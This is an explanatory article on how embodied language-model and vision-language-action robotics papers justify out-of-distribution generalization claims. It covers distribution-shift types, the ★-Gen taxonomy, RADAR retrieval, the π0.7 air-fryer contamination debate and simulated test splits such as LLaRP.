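# How embodied language-model papers support claims of out-of-distribution generalization

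## Embodied language models and what a generalization claim says

An embodied language model is a language model, or a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text), whose output controls a robot or a simulated body. The approach is appealing because the model starts with broad knowledge. A model trained on a large part of the public internet has learned something about sponges, drinks and kitchens before anyone connects it to an arm, whereas an older factory robot repeats a programmed motion in a space that engineers have arranged around it. Researchers who build robots with these models therefore usually claim not only that the robot did what it had practised, but also that it can handle objects, rooms or instructions that were missing from its training, which they call out-of-distribution generalization. The strength of that claim depends on how the robot's software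 divides the work, what data it was trained on and what the testers changed.

### Planner models and vision-language-action models

There are two main designs. In the older one, a planner model chooses among skills that the robot already has, or writes code that calls them. A skill is a small controller, trained beforehand, for something like "pick up the sponge". Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built an influential early example, SayCan. If someone tells a robot about a spilled drink, a language model on its own may suggest a vacuum cleaner, whether or not the kitchen contains one. SayCan guards against this by scoring every skill twice:

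$$\text{score}(\pi) = p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $i$ is the person's instruction and $\ell_\pi$ is the text label of skill $\pi$. The language model supplies the first factor, the probability that this label is a sensible next step. A separately trained value function supplies the second, the probability that the skill will succeed ($c_\pi$) from the robot's current state $s$. The robot runs the skill with the highest product, adds its label to the plan so far, and repeats until the best-scoring choice is "done". The robot can only run skills on its list, which drew on 551 proposed skills involving 17 objects.

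A vision-language-action model, or VLA, works without the list. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movement commands directly. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name and represented movements as text. Each command gives the change in the gripper's position and rotation, how far the gripper opens, and whether to stop. The researchers divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 steps, so that a movement becomes a short string of whole numbers, and trained existing vision-language models to produce those strings the way they produce words. Many newer VLAs add a separate network, often called an action expert, that generates smooth, continuous movements.

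The design matters when a robot encounters something new. A planner model can produce a sensible plan for an unfamiliar instruction and still fail because none of its listed skills can grip the object on the table. In a VLA, one system handles both understanding and gripping, so it is harder to tell which went wrong. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that recognizing a new cup does not settle how to grip it.

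Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, date the first phase of work on embodied language models to 2018–2021, when roboticists used ready-made language and vision models to recognize objects and parse requests while hand-engineered controllers moved the robots. Google's SayCan followed in 2022 and its RT-2 in 2023. *OpenVLA* (2024) then introduced a VLA that is free to download. The model has seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Over 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters. Current systems often combine a planner with a VLA. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a Google planner model that can direct any VLA to carry out movements. Google DeepMind (2026) released that planner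 in July together with new VLAs, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced the family's newest VLA in November.

### What the models learn from

Training data means everything a model learned from. These systems learn first from web data (text, captioned images, and questions about pictures) and then from general robot data, usually pooled from many tasks and often from many kinds of robot. Some developers finish by adding fine-tuning data for a particular task or place.

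Robot data consists mostly of demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task, or does the task with a hand-held gripper that carries a camera. The recording pairs each image and instruction with the movement the person made, and training adjusts the model until it reproduces those movements. Roboticists call this imitation learning, and it is weak on anything the demonstrators never did. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, August 2026), a paper on a large VLA, observes that a policy trained this way remains limited by the situations its demonstrations cover and the quality of the behaviour in them.

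A test object can be new to one stage of training but familiar from another. RT-2's robot data came from 13 robots that spent 17 months in an office kitchen, yet the model could follow an instruction to move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift. It had learned the face from web data and the movement from robot data. Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* as early anecdotal evidence of transfer. Brohan and colleagues report that web data widened the range of objects and instructions the robot could handle but added no new motions, so the claim that RT-2 generalizes applies to what things look like and what people call them, not to how the arm moves.

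Readers often cannot inspect the data used in the web pretraining stage. OpenVLA is built on two image encoders and a language model whose developers released the weights but not the training data, so nobody outside those companies can establish whether a given test object was new to OpenVLA.

### The basic vocabulary

A policy maps a robot's camera images and instructions to its actions. A rollout is one attempt by a policy at one task, from start to success, failure or timeout. The success rate is the share of rollouts that meet a stated criterion, and policies with the same success rate can still differ in how well they do the task. When Ye and colleagues compared four versions of their model at folding clothes, all four succeeded every time, but their average scores on a finer scale ranged from 68.3% to 88.3%.

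A test is in-distribution when its conditions come from the same source as the data from a named stage of training, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ from that data in some stated respect. An in-distribution test need not repeat the training conditions exactly. Brohan and colleagues varied the placement of objects, the time of day and the robot's position even in the tests they counted as in-distribution.

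Held-out material is whatever researchers keep out of training and tuning so that they can test on it. It is not necessarily OOD. If they set aside every tenth recording from one kitchen, the test recordings are new, but they come from the same kitchen as the training recordings.

"Zero-shot" is the least consistently used of these terms. It should mean that the model had no examples of the test task, but authors differ on what counts as an example. Ahn and colleagues describe their 101 kitchen tasks as zero-shot, although the robot had already learned the required skills and the language model's prompt contained sample plans. The new element was the combination of steps. Ye and colleagues use the term for what their model can do straight after general training, with no fine-tuning for the task, and the general training data already covers some of the tasks they test this way. A zero-shot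 result can therefore be entirely in-distribution, and readers who treat the two terms as opposites will misread many papers.

### The parts of an out-of-distribution claim

A complete OOD claim consists roughly of a success rate and six other facts for the reader to find: which policy was tested, what data it was trained on, what the test conditions were, how those conditions differ from the training data, what other result the success rate is compared with, and how many rollouts were run.

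Headline figures usually come with only a few of the details needed to judge a generalization claim. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reported that a humanoid robot running Gemini Robotics 2.5 reached 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where it picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into assembly order. The chief executive of the robot's manufacturer credited several weeks of additional training for much of the performance, and the companies did not disclose how many trials they ran. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from the figure about how the model would handle unfamiliar work.

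The GigaBrain-0.7 paper discloses far more, so it is a fairer example to analyze. Ye and colleagues call a task in-distribution if the training set represents its objects and configurations, and OOD if it requires generalization to "unseen objects, layouts, or instructions". They typically run 10 to 20 trials per configuration and count a trial as a success only if the robot completes the whole task. Straight after general training, they tested the model on the PiPER, a low-cost, two-armed tabletop robot, and on their own H01 humanoid. On longer manipulation tasks, the PiPER's average success rate was 63.3% in-distribution and 26.7% OOD, while the H01's was 58.3% in-distribution and 13.3% OOD.

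| Part of the claim | What Ye and colleagues state | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One GigaBrain-0.7 model, with no fine-tuning for the tested tasks | Whether it is the released version, which had a further round of training |
| Training data | 37,257 hours of recorded or generated activity, broken down by source, and 272 million image-text samples | The web data behind the ready-made vision-language model they started from; a way to look up whether a given object occurs |
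| Test conditions | Two robots, three OOD manipulation tasks on each, pictures of sample rollouts | The objects, scenes and starting positions behind each success rate |
| What differs | New objects, layouts or instructions, spelled out for a few illustrated cases | Which of these changed in each scored task |
| Comparison | The same model's success rate on in-distribution tasks | Matched versions of the same tasks; another model on the OOD tasks |
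| Number of trials | "Typically" 10 to 20 per configuration | The count behind each rate |

Whether a task counts as unseen depends on which training data is considered. In one illustrated case, the H01 robot handles grapes, and Ye and colleagues write that its training data did not include grapes, the test scene or the particular combination of steps. But the H01 is one of 16 kinds of robot in the corpus. Ye and colleagues do not say whether any of the other 15 ever picked up grapes, and the 272 million image-text samples almost certainly include pictures of them. "Unseen" here means absent from this robot's training data, which makes the test narrower than the word alone suggests. It is still a real test, because the model has to apply what it learned elsewhere to a robot that has no training data with grapes.

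The comparison is the weaker part, because the H01's success rate fell from 58.3% to 13.3% between two sets of mostly different tasks. Clothes folding appears in both, but the other in-distribution tasks are tidying a couch and disposing of trash, while the other OOD tasks are sorting items and heating something in a microwave. The microwave task may be harder however much the robot practices. The averages also obscure differences between tasks. On each robot, one OOD task never succeeded. The H01's other two succeeded 30% and 10% of the time, and with 10 to 20 trials, a rate of 10% is one or two successes. Ye and colleagues treat the drop as a present limit of the model, and report that generalization weakens most when objects, scenes and task structure all change at once. Their figures support the claim that the policy sometimes completes tasks outside the robot's own data, well below its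 usual rate, but how much of the shortfall comes from unfamiliarity remains open.

Some of their scores on simulated and image-based tests are not held-out results. After scoring 0.462 on MiMo-Embodied, a set of benchmarks for visual and spatial understanding, the team added MiMo data to the training mixture and reached 0.570. They say that the later score is not a held-out result and correctly use the earlier one when they compare models. They are less explicit about simulation. Their training data includes trajectories from RoboTwin 2.0 and EBench, two simulated benchmarks on which they later report leading scores among the models they compare. RoboTwin's official procedure allows training on its tasks, but the scores on both benchmarks cannot count as performance on unfamiliar tasks.

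Researchers can strengthen such claims in several ways. They can compare the test with the training data directly, use a program to control what is new in simulated test splits and randomized scenes, or change one factor at a time in a task the robot already knows. They can also test the robot in homes it has never entered, or exclude entire kinds of hazard from training and then test on them. The strength of the evidence from any of these tests depends on the baselines and trial statistics, which matter especially when someone proposes to deploy a robot based on the results.

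## Comparing the test with the training data: what counts as a real distribution shift

Researchers can check whether a test is new to a robot by searching the training data for something similar, but they first need a rule for what counts as similar. Requiring a pixel-for-pixel match would make every rollout count as new, since no two camera frames are identical, but a rule can also be so loose that no test in a kitchen counts as new.

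### Four kinds of shift

Statisticians describe the problem with probability distributions. Let $x$ be the policy's input (camera images and an instruction) and $a$ an action. Training inputs follow the distribution $p_{\text{train}}(x)$, and test inputs follow $p_{\text{test}}(x)$. A third distribution, $p^*(a \mid x)$, gives the actions a competent expert would choose given $x$.

Under covariate shift, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ differ while $p^*(a \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a robot that trained mostly by day and works mostly at night sees a different mix of images, but the right action for any given image stays the same.

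The correct action for the same input can also change between training and test, so that $p^*(a \mid x)$ itself differs. Statisticians often call this concept shift. For example, every opaque carton in training might be full, while the cartons in the test are nearly empty. The robot receives the same picture and the same words, but it should lift more gently.

A test point $x$ lies outside the training support when $p_{\text{train}}(x) = 0$, meaning that the training conditions never produce anything like it. Night-time images that are rare in training still lie inside the support. If the demonstrators worked only in daylight, night-time images lie outside it, and the policy has no examples of them to learn from.

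New combinations of familiar parts are a special case of distribution shift. If $x$ consists of an object $u$ and a destination $v$, each may occur in training, so that $p_{\text{train}}(u) > 0$ and $p_{\text{train}}(v) > 0$, while the two never occur together, so that $p_{\text{train}}(u, v) = 0$. For example, a robot trained to put lemons in bowls and apples on plates might be tested on putting a lemon on a plate. Roboticists call success on such a test compositional generalization.

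The definitions are exact but awkward to use on robots. Nobody can write down $p_{\text{train}}$ for a million recordings. The definitions also do not separate easy changes from hard ones. If someone moves the lemon twenty centimeters, the arm has to move differently, but this is formally covariate shift, just like a new tablecloth. The image shows where the lemon is, so the rule that links images to movements stays the same.

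### Sorting shifts by what changes for the robot

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, proposed ★-Gen, which classifies changes to a base task by how they affect the policy's inputs and required output. A change is visual if it alters the distribution of initial camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioral if an expert would act differently. One change can be several of these at once, which gives seven categories. Within these categories are 22 finer axes, such as lighting and similar image effects, object position, or the verb in the instruction.

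| What changes | Number of axes | Example, starting from "put carrot on plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 4 | The table has a different color |
| Semantic only | 5 | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Behavioral only | 2 | The carrot looks the same but is heavier |
| Visual and behavioral | 5 | The carrot lies somewhere else |
| Semantic and behavioral | 4 | "Put carrot in sink" |
| Visual and semantic | 1 | The carrot has a new color, and the instruction names it |
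| All three | 1 | A zucchini replaces the carrot |

The moved carrot and the recolored table now fall into different categories, whereas the formal notions could not distinguish them. The two purely behavioral axes also cover concept shift, since they include changes in hidden properties of objects and scenes, such as weight or friction, that change the correct action but leave the opening image and the instruction the same.

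The taxonomy also shows where older tests were loosely defined. RT-2's developers used one heading, "behavior generalization", for many changes that ★-Gen separates. OpenVLA's developers defined their changes relative to a scene from the training mixture that they had tried to rebuild, and Gao and colleagues point out that an imperfect copy can introduce unintended differences. ★-Gen is also limited, because it describes how a test differs from a base task that the researchers picked, while a policy trained on a large mixture has seen far more than that task.

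### RADAR: searching the data for a match

Jensen Gao, the first author of the ★-Gen paper, later worked with researchers at Stanford, Google DeepMind and Princeton on a way to compare a test with an entire dataset. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, call the method RADAR. It rests on two kinds of match. A demonstration is a visual match if its opening image could have come from the test. It is a behavioral match if the movement recorded in it would be the right one for the test. The test then gets one of three labels:

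- in-distribution, if some demonstration matches it in both respects;
- visual generalization, if no demonstration does that but at least one matches in behavior;
- behavioral generalization, if no demonstration matches in behavior.

Their example is the instruction "put the lemon on the plate". If the training data contains the same scene in slightly different light, the test is in-distribution. If the closest demonstration shows the same movement on a table with extra objects, the test requires visual generalization. If every demonstration has the lemon or the plate in a different place from the test, it requires behavioral generalization. The instruction must also match, so a demonstration that begins with an identical image doesn't count if its instruction was to move the apple.

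RADAR ignores changes in wording alone, partly because language models can handle those more easily. This omission is questionable because Gao and his co-authors on the earlier ★-Gen benchmarks found that freely available VLAs often struggled with semantic changes, despite being trained on large amounts of text.

RADAR works in two steps. The first, retrieval, narrows down the demonstrations, because examining a million of them one by one with a vision-language model would take a lot of compute. RADAR runs the opening image and instruction of every demonstration through an existing VLA and saves some of the network's internal activity as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It does the same for the test, then keeps the $k$ demonstrations whose embeddings are closest to the test's by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. The controlled experiments used $k =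 20$.

Gao and colleagues chose a VLA for this job because the embedding from a network trained on robot movements should shift more when a change calls for a new movement than when it only alters appearance. A small check supported this, using edited photographs of a knife with the instruction "put utensil on plate". Replacing the knife with a fork or a spoon that had the same handle in the same position shifted the embedding by 0.021 and 0.064, respectively, while moving the knife shifted it by 0.145. In a related check, however, combining several visual edits, ending with a granite counter, produced a distance of 0.201, compared with 0.130 for moving the knife. Retrieval could then miss the right demonstration, and RADAR would classify a purely visual change as behavioral.

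In the second step a vision-language model compares the test with each retrieved demonstration. It works through seven axes from ★-Gen, three visual and four behavioral. Any difference on a behavioral axis makes the pair behavioral; failing that, any visual difference makes it visual; otherwise the pair is in-distribution. RADAR then gives the test the most familiar label that turned up. With the labels ordered from in-distribution through visual to behavioral, and $\ell_i$ the label for demonstration $i$, the verdict is

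$$\hat{y} = \min_{i = 1, \dots, k} \ell_i$$

To measure how often the verdict is right, the team needed tests with known answers. They recorded 2,328 task variations on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot that put fruit and bowls on a plate, unzipped lunchbags and folded dresses. For each of 200 held-out tests, they assembled training sets that contained near copies of the test, only visual variants of it, or no demonstration of the movement it required.

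With VLA embeddings, recall (the share of relevant demonstrations that a search returns) exceeded 95% for near copies when the search returned less than 5% of the dataset. Across the experiments, Gao and colleagues report recall of 80–90% when the search returned 5–10% of the data. RADAR needs only one relevant demonstration, and when one existed, over 96% of the retrieved sets of 20 included it or another relevant one.

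Results varied much more in the comparison step. These are the shares of tests that RADAR labeled correctly with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best of the three models on two of the three task families. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Task family | Overall | Truly in-distribution | Truly visual | Truly behavioral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | 92.5% | 94.9% | 82.7% | 100.0% |
| Unzip lunchbag | 72.8% | 93.8% | 71.4% | 54.0% |
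| Fold dress | 55.2% | 98.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A lunchbag turned by a few degrees, or a dress one size larger, looks nearly the same in an overhead photograph, but the grippers have to go to different places. The vision-language model often missed such differences. RADAR also tended to err toward calling tests in-distribution, mislabeling 64 tests this way across the three families. The verdict rule makes this error more likely, because one mistaken "in-distribution" among 20 comparisons is enough to decide the verdict. On cloth and bags, an in-distribution label from RADAR is therefore weak evidence that a test is familiar. The ★-Gen axes do help, since in a simpler version of the method, accuracy on the lunchbags fell from 61.0% to 45.3% when the researchers removed the axes from the model's instructions.

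RADAR uses only the opening image and the instruction, so it cannot detect differences that appear in neither, such as a heavier carrot or a peg that fits its hole more tightly. It will therefore miss the cases closest to concept shift.

Gao and colleagues also applied RADAR to existing benchmarks. One was BridgeV2-★, a set of real-robot tests from the ★-Gen work, built around a public collection of demonstrations called Bridge V2. On 35 of its tests, RADAR agreed with the designers' labels 77.1% of the time, and most disagreements came from subtle visual changes. But the agreement depended on a small part of the training data, the demonstrations of the base tasks that the designers had added themselves. Their finer labels hold only relative to those base tasks. None of the demonstrations retrieved from Bridge V2 itself contained the exact behavior that any test required, so when compared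 with Bridge V2 alone, all 35 tests were classified as behavioral generalization.

RADAR's labels also differed from those of human evaluators on some tests of policies trained on over a million ALOHA 2 demonstrations. The evaluators had labeled certain scenes in-distribution although people were visible in the background. RADAR labeled these scenes visual generalization, which was correct under the definitions. The label does not show whether a person in the background affects the policy.

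### The same lemon at three stages of training

RADAR can use any dataset as its reference, such as everything a policy saw in pretraining or a narrow set from the end of training, and the label can change depending on which is used. Bridge V2 is one example of this problem.

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a VLA on fifty demonstrations in which the lemon lies to the left of the plate, then tests the robot with the lemon on the right and a mug beside it. Compared with the fine-tuning data, this is behavioral generalization, because none of the demonstrations contains a reach to the right. If the comparison also covers the general robot data, and one episode there shows the same kind of arm picking up a lemon from the test position on an otherwise empty table, the test becomes visual generalization. If another such episode includes the mug, the test is in-distribution. The web data contains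 many pictures of lemons but no arm movements, so a behavioral match is impossible and the three labels don't help; comparing the test with this data shows only that the model has learned what a lemon looks like.

Each label depends on whether a matching demonstration exists, so adding data can make a test more familiar but never less. Comparing a test with only the fine-tuning data will therefore always show at least as much novelty as comparing it with all the training data. Both comparisons are legitimate. The fine-tuning data is the right reference for a claim that what a robot learned in fine-tuning carried over to new positions, but a claim that it did something nobody had ever demonstrated to it requires comparison with all the training data.

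### The air fryer

Comparing a test with all the training data is difficult even for the data's owners. Physical Intelligence's April 2026 announcement, *π0.7*, introduced a VLA of about five billion parameters and credited it with the first signs of compositional generalization. The main example was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer with a two-armed mobile robot, a task for which the company had not collected demonstrations.

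Given just that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. The team then talked it through the task one step at a time: grasp the handle with the left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in, close the air fryer. The robot did much better with this coaching. In *π0.7*, the technical report on the model, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe using the coaching instructions to train a high-level policy that prompts the VLA step by step in place of the human coach. Without any new recordings of movements, the robot then did roughly as well alone as it had with a human coach.

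Physical Intelligence wanted to know where its model had learned about air fryers. "After a lot of searching", the company found two episodes, recorded in a home, in which a robot closes an air fryer. One label described pushing the frying basket in, and the other described placing the basket at the far left of the counter. The company also found material in DROID, a public dataset recorded with Franka arms. It described all of this as "quite different" from what its mobile robot did, and took the robot's success as a sign that the model had combined behaviors into something new.

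The technology news site The Decoder disagreed after looking at the DROID video. *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the Franka arm in the video opens the air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside, which is structurally very close to loading a sweet potato. The article compares this overlap to data contamination in language models, where test questions appear word for word or nearly so in the training text.

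Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with a dataset so large, it is difficult in practice to establish which tasks are truly "seen" or "unseen". Related skills may appear in the data under another label or occur incidentally during another task. π0.7 trains partly on recordings of earlier models under evaluation, but they prevented one source of leakage by excluding recordings of any generalization test from the training data. They report that the model often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in the training data, and 60–80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. This gap suggests that the "unseen" group is at least less familiar, though it may also contain harder tasks.

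The two sides are partly talking about different things. The test's movements are new even compared with the DROID episode, because a Franka arm handling a bottle does not supply the motions of a mobile robot that opens the drawer with one hand and loads it with the other. Under RADAR's definitions, this would be behavioral generalization. But the sequence of steps is not new, because the DROID arm had already opened a drawer and put something in it.

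Coaching makes the claim even harder to assess, because the coach supplied the order of the steps. In the coached runs, the model carried out each short instruction on an appliance that barely appeared in its training data, which is an achievement but doesn't show that it could work out how to use an air fryer. In the later runs without a coach, the high-level policy had already trained on instructions for this task, so the task was no longer unseen for that part of the system.

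The wording of the instructions also mattered. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a republished press article, success in an early air-fryer trial rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour rewording its instructions. Rewording until the robot succeeds tunes on the test, even if no parameter changes. The 95% is therefore the success rate a practiced user can get, while the 5% is closer to how the model performs on a first encounter.

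### Is recombination enough?

Ai and colleagues reply that the model may well be "remixing" skills from other situations, but that remixing is the essence of compositional generalization. They add that it hardly matters to the user whether a behavior is truly new or a new combination of old parts, since either way nobody has to collect data for the task.

This definition is sound. Compositional generalization requires familiar parts, so finding them in the training data doesn't undermine the claim. But it also requires that the combination be absent from that data, and the DROID episode had already combined the parts at the level of steps. The reply therefore addresses the complaint that the robot had seen air fryers before, but not The Decoder's objection.

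The practical argument doesn't extend beyond the air fryer. If the robot succeeded because one training episode happened to resemble the task, it will manage a waffle iron only if another episode happens to resemble that. If it recombines skills, it should manage any appliance whose lids, handles and buttons it knows separately. Users need to know which explanation is right to predict what else the robot can do.

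Finding the nearest episode does not settle this, whether a person or a program does the searching. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat questions of this kind as causal. They define the effect of a change $a$ to a training recipe $\psi$ on an outcome $y$ as

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

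where $\emptyset$ stands for leaving the recipe alone. For the air fryer, $a$ would be the deletion of the DROID episodes and $y$ the success rate, and measuring the effect would mean training π0.7 again without them. That is expensive, and the cheap substitutes are shaky. Influence functions estimate what would happen if one training example counted for less, without any retraining. They are accurate for simple statistical models, but König and colleagues report that their assumptions fail for the largest networks. Physical Intelligence did retrain π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data, and performance on short unseen tasks fell, but that experiment concerns variety in general and not these episodes.

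### What happened with image models

Researchers have already run such deletions on the training data of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned web images, and the result depended on what they deleted. CLIP handles sketches, paintings and odd photographs much better than older models trained on ImageNet, a collection of mostly ordinary photographs. The suspected reason was simply that CLIP's training data included many sketches.

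In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the web images that most resembled the test images, until the remaining data was no closer to the tests than ImageNet is, and then retrained CLIP. It lost accuracy on some tests, but its overall performance stayed high, so close resemblance between individual images could not be the main explanation for that performance. A year later, Mayilvahanan and a partly different group removed whole styles of image (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*), so that a model trained only on natural photographs had to recognize drawings and other renditions. They found that a significant part of the apparent robustness came from training images in the same style as the test.

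Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often individual concepts appeared in pretraining data. Across 34 models, accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of that count, so each further gain of the same size required several times as many examples. The pattern held when they controlled for close similarity between training and test samples.

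If robots behave similarly, deleting the one DROID episode that most resembles the sweet-potato task might have little effect on performance, but deleting every episode in which any arm opens a drawer and puts something inside might have a large effect. Nobody has published either experiment for π0.7.

König and colleagues discuss evidence that newer language models appear to learn more efficiently partly because developers have increasingly matched the training data to benchmark tasks. Comparing an older and a newer VLA on kitchen chores has the same weakness if the newer one trained in more kitchens.

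### A usable criterion

Stulp and colleagues ask benchmark designers to state which objects, tasks and robots belong to training and which to testing, to label how new each test is or at least measure its similarity to the training data, and to document what pretraining covered. They doubt that labeling everything is still feasible when the underlying models were trained on thousands of kinds of objects and places. A single claim requires less documentation. A reader can treat a shift as real if the researchers name the data they compared the test with, name the factor that differs, measure the difference, and explain why that factor matters for the task.

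Papers most often leave out how far the test is from the training data. Physical units are the best measure where they exist. For example, the lemon lay fifteen centimeters beyond any position in the fine-tuning data. An embedding distance can also work, but only when reported with the distance for a known change. The spoon's 0.064 is hard to interpret without knowing that moving the knife gives 0.145. Because almost any test differs from the training data in some respect, a paper also needs to give a reason to expect the difference to affect the policy. A bystander in the background changes the images, for instance, but a claim based on that change needs some reason to think that bystanders disturb the policy.

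One of π0.7's other results comes much closer to meeting the criterion than the air fryer does. Ai and colleagues had the model fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. Its folding data came mostly from small, light robots, and none came from the UR5e. This identifies both the training data and the factor that changed, the robot's body. The UR5e arms are longer and heavier and stand at the sides of the table, so they need a different grip. Human operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped from straight above on the UR5e. No common scale exists for the distance between two robots, but the team found a rough substitute in the success rate of ten experienced operators who had also never folded shirts on the UR5e. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first tries, compared with 80% for π0.7.

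The air-fryer test, by contrast, changed the appliance, the food and the room together, and the team found the nearest training episodes only afterwards. In a stricter test, the team would search the training data first, pick an appliance that opens in a way no robot episode or human video shows, publish the ten closest episodes, and keep the room and the food as they were in training.

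## Simulated test splits and randomized scenes

Simulators make it easy to control what a policy encounters in training, because a program builds every scene and can record exactly what it contains. Researchers can decide beforehand which objects, houses or wordings to exclude from training, then test the policy on them in thousands of rollouts. The claims they can then make depend on how they divided the scenes.

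### How a scenario set is built

A scene's factors are the parts of it that can vary, such as the brightness of the lights or the position of an apple. A template is a task with blanks in it, such as "Move an OBJECT to the RECEPTACLE", plus rules about what may fill the blanks. A scenario generator is the program that fills the blanks and sets the factors. It usually starts from a random seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so anyone who reuses the seed gets the same scene. The split then assigns scenes to training or testing.

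Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, built a large set of tidying tasks this way for a simulated robot. Each template pairs a goal with 11 ways of asking for it. The goal is a logical condition that the simulator can check, such as whether an object of type "apple" is on top of the table. The generator picks a template, fills the blanks, chooses a house with the right furniture and scatters the objects. A planning program that knows the whole scene then tries to solve the task, and the researchers discard it if the planner runs out of time or needs more than 32 steps. The final set has 282 templates and about 151,000 instructions.

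### Five kinds of hold-out

Suppose a generator builds tabletop scenes for training. It sets the lights to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal brightness, chosen uniformly at random, and makes the table either wood or marble. It never lights a marble table above 1.2 times normal brightness, and it never moves the camera. Researchers could hold out test scenes from this generator in five ways.

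| What training leaves out | Example of a test scene | How it relates to training |
|---|---|---|
| Some random seeds | A wooden table at brightness 0.83, from an unused seed | Same distribution |
| Values outside a range | A wooden table at brightness 2.0 | A familiar factor goes further than before |
| A combination | A marble table at brightness 1.4 | Both values are familiar, but never together |
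| A whole factor | The camera is 10 centimeters further left | Something that was always fixed has changed |
| Anything made later | A kitchen that a designer builds after training ends | Depends on the kitchen |

New seeds are the most common choice and the weakest evidence of generalization. Let $z$ be the list of factor values in a scene, which the generator draws from a distribution $p(z)$, and let $s_\pi(z)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds there. A test on new seeds estimates

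$$S(p) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\left[s_\pi(z)\right]$$

The training and test scenes came from the same distribution $p$, so the test is in-distribution by definition. If training used 1,000 seeds, a newly drawn brightness is on average about 0.0005 away from the nearest training value.

Testing on new seeds is still worthwhile because it can expose a policy that has only memorized its training scenes. The test also gets harder as the number of factors grows, because the training scenes become sparser. With ten independent factors, a box that covers half of every factor's range contains only about one in 1,000 training scenes, since $2^{-10} \approx 1/1{,}000$. A policy that succeeds on new seeds has learned to interpolate between examples. But the result doesn't measure performance under conditions the generator cannot produce, no matter how many seeds the researchers run.

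The other tests draw scenes from a different distribution $q$ and estimate $S(q)$. How far a value falls outside the range matters. A brightness of 1.51 is formally out-of-distribution but practically identical to 1.5, whereas at 2.0 the camera image may wash out. The marble table at brightness 1.4 is a small case of compositional generalization.

Moving the camera is a different kind of change from varying the lighting. While the camera is fixed, each point in the image corresponds to one point on the table, and the policy can learn to rely on that correspondence. Varying the lighting during training does not discourage this, because the correspondence stays the same. Once the camera moves, a lemon at the same pixel can require a different reach.

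Creating a test after training rules out the possibility that the model succeeded because it had already seen the test or its solutions, but it doesn't by itself make the test conditions unfamiliar. For example, a new kitchen made with the same generator as the training kitchens differs from them only in its random seed.

### LLaRP: new instructions, familiar skills

Szot and colleagues at Apple used their tasks to test a policy called LLaRP. They froze a language model with seven billion parameters and attached small networks that feed in camera images and choose among 70 skills, such as picking up an apple or going to the left counter. Only these networks learned, through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They then tested the policy on over 1,000 unseen tasks in houses absent from training. Some tasks reworded a familiar request, and others required a new behavior.

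Averaged across tests, LLaRP succeeded 42% of the time. The best comparison policy built on an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a fixed-size memory from step to step, reached 25%. The best zero-shot language model, a version of ChatGPT that received text feedback but no images, reached 22%. Success rates varied greatly between tests.

| Type of test | What changes | LLaRP | LSTM | ChatGPT |
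|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions | Only the house | 96% | 95% | 52% |
| Rewording | Verbs and word order | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| Rewording | The apple becomes "the round red fruit" | 26% | 6% | 24% |
| Rewording | A situation implies which object to bring | 34% | 15% | 10% |
| Rewording | An irrelevant sentence precedes the request | 32% | 5% | 11% |
| Rewording | Furniture identified by its position | 8% | 4% | 0% |
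| New behavior | An object held out from simple requests | 95% | 83% | 61% |
| New behavior | Three objects, after at most two in training | 47% | 19% | 24% |
| New behavior | "All the apples" | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| New behavior | "If the fridge is open…" | 39% | 10% | 5% |

The new houses barely affected the results because training and testing use the same robot, 70 skills and named pieces of furniture. The robot also never has to grip anything. If it stands near an apple and chooses to pick it up, the simulator places the apple in the gripper. The benchmark therefore tests whether a policy understands a request and keeps track of it while searching a house, not whether it can physically handle objects.

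The "novel object" test is also narrower than its name suggests. Szot and colleagues kept five objects, including a mug and an orange, out of the training instructions that ask for a single object, so the test holds out combinations of object and instruction type. The 95% score suggests that the policy was trained to pick up these objects under other instructions. LLaRP's output network has one slot per skill and doesn't take the skill's name as input, so without that training it would have had little basis for selecting the slot that picks up an orange.

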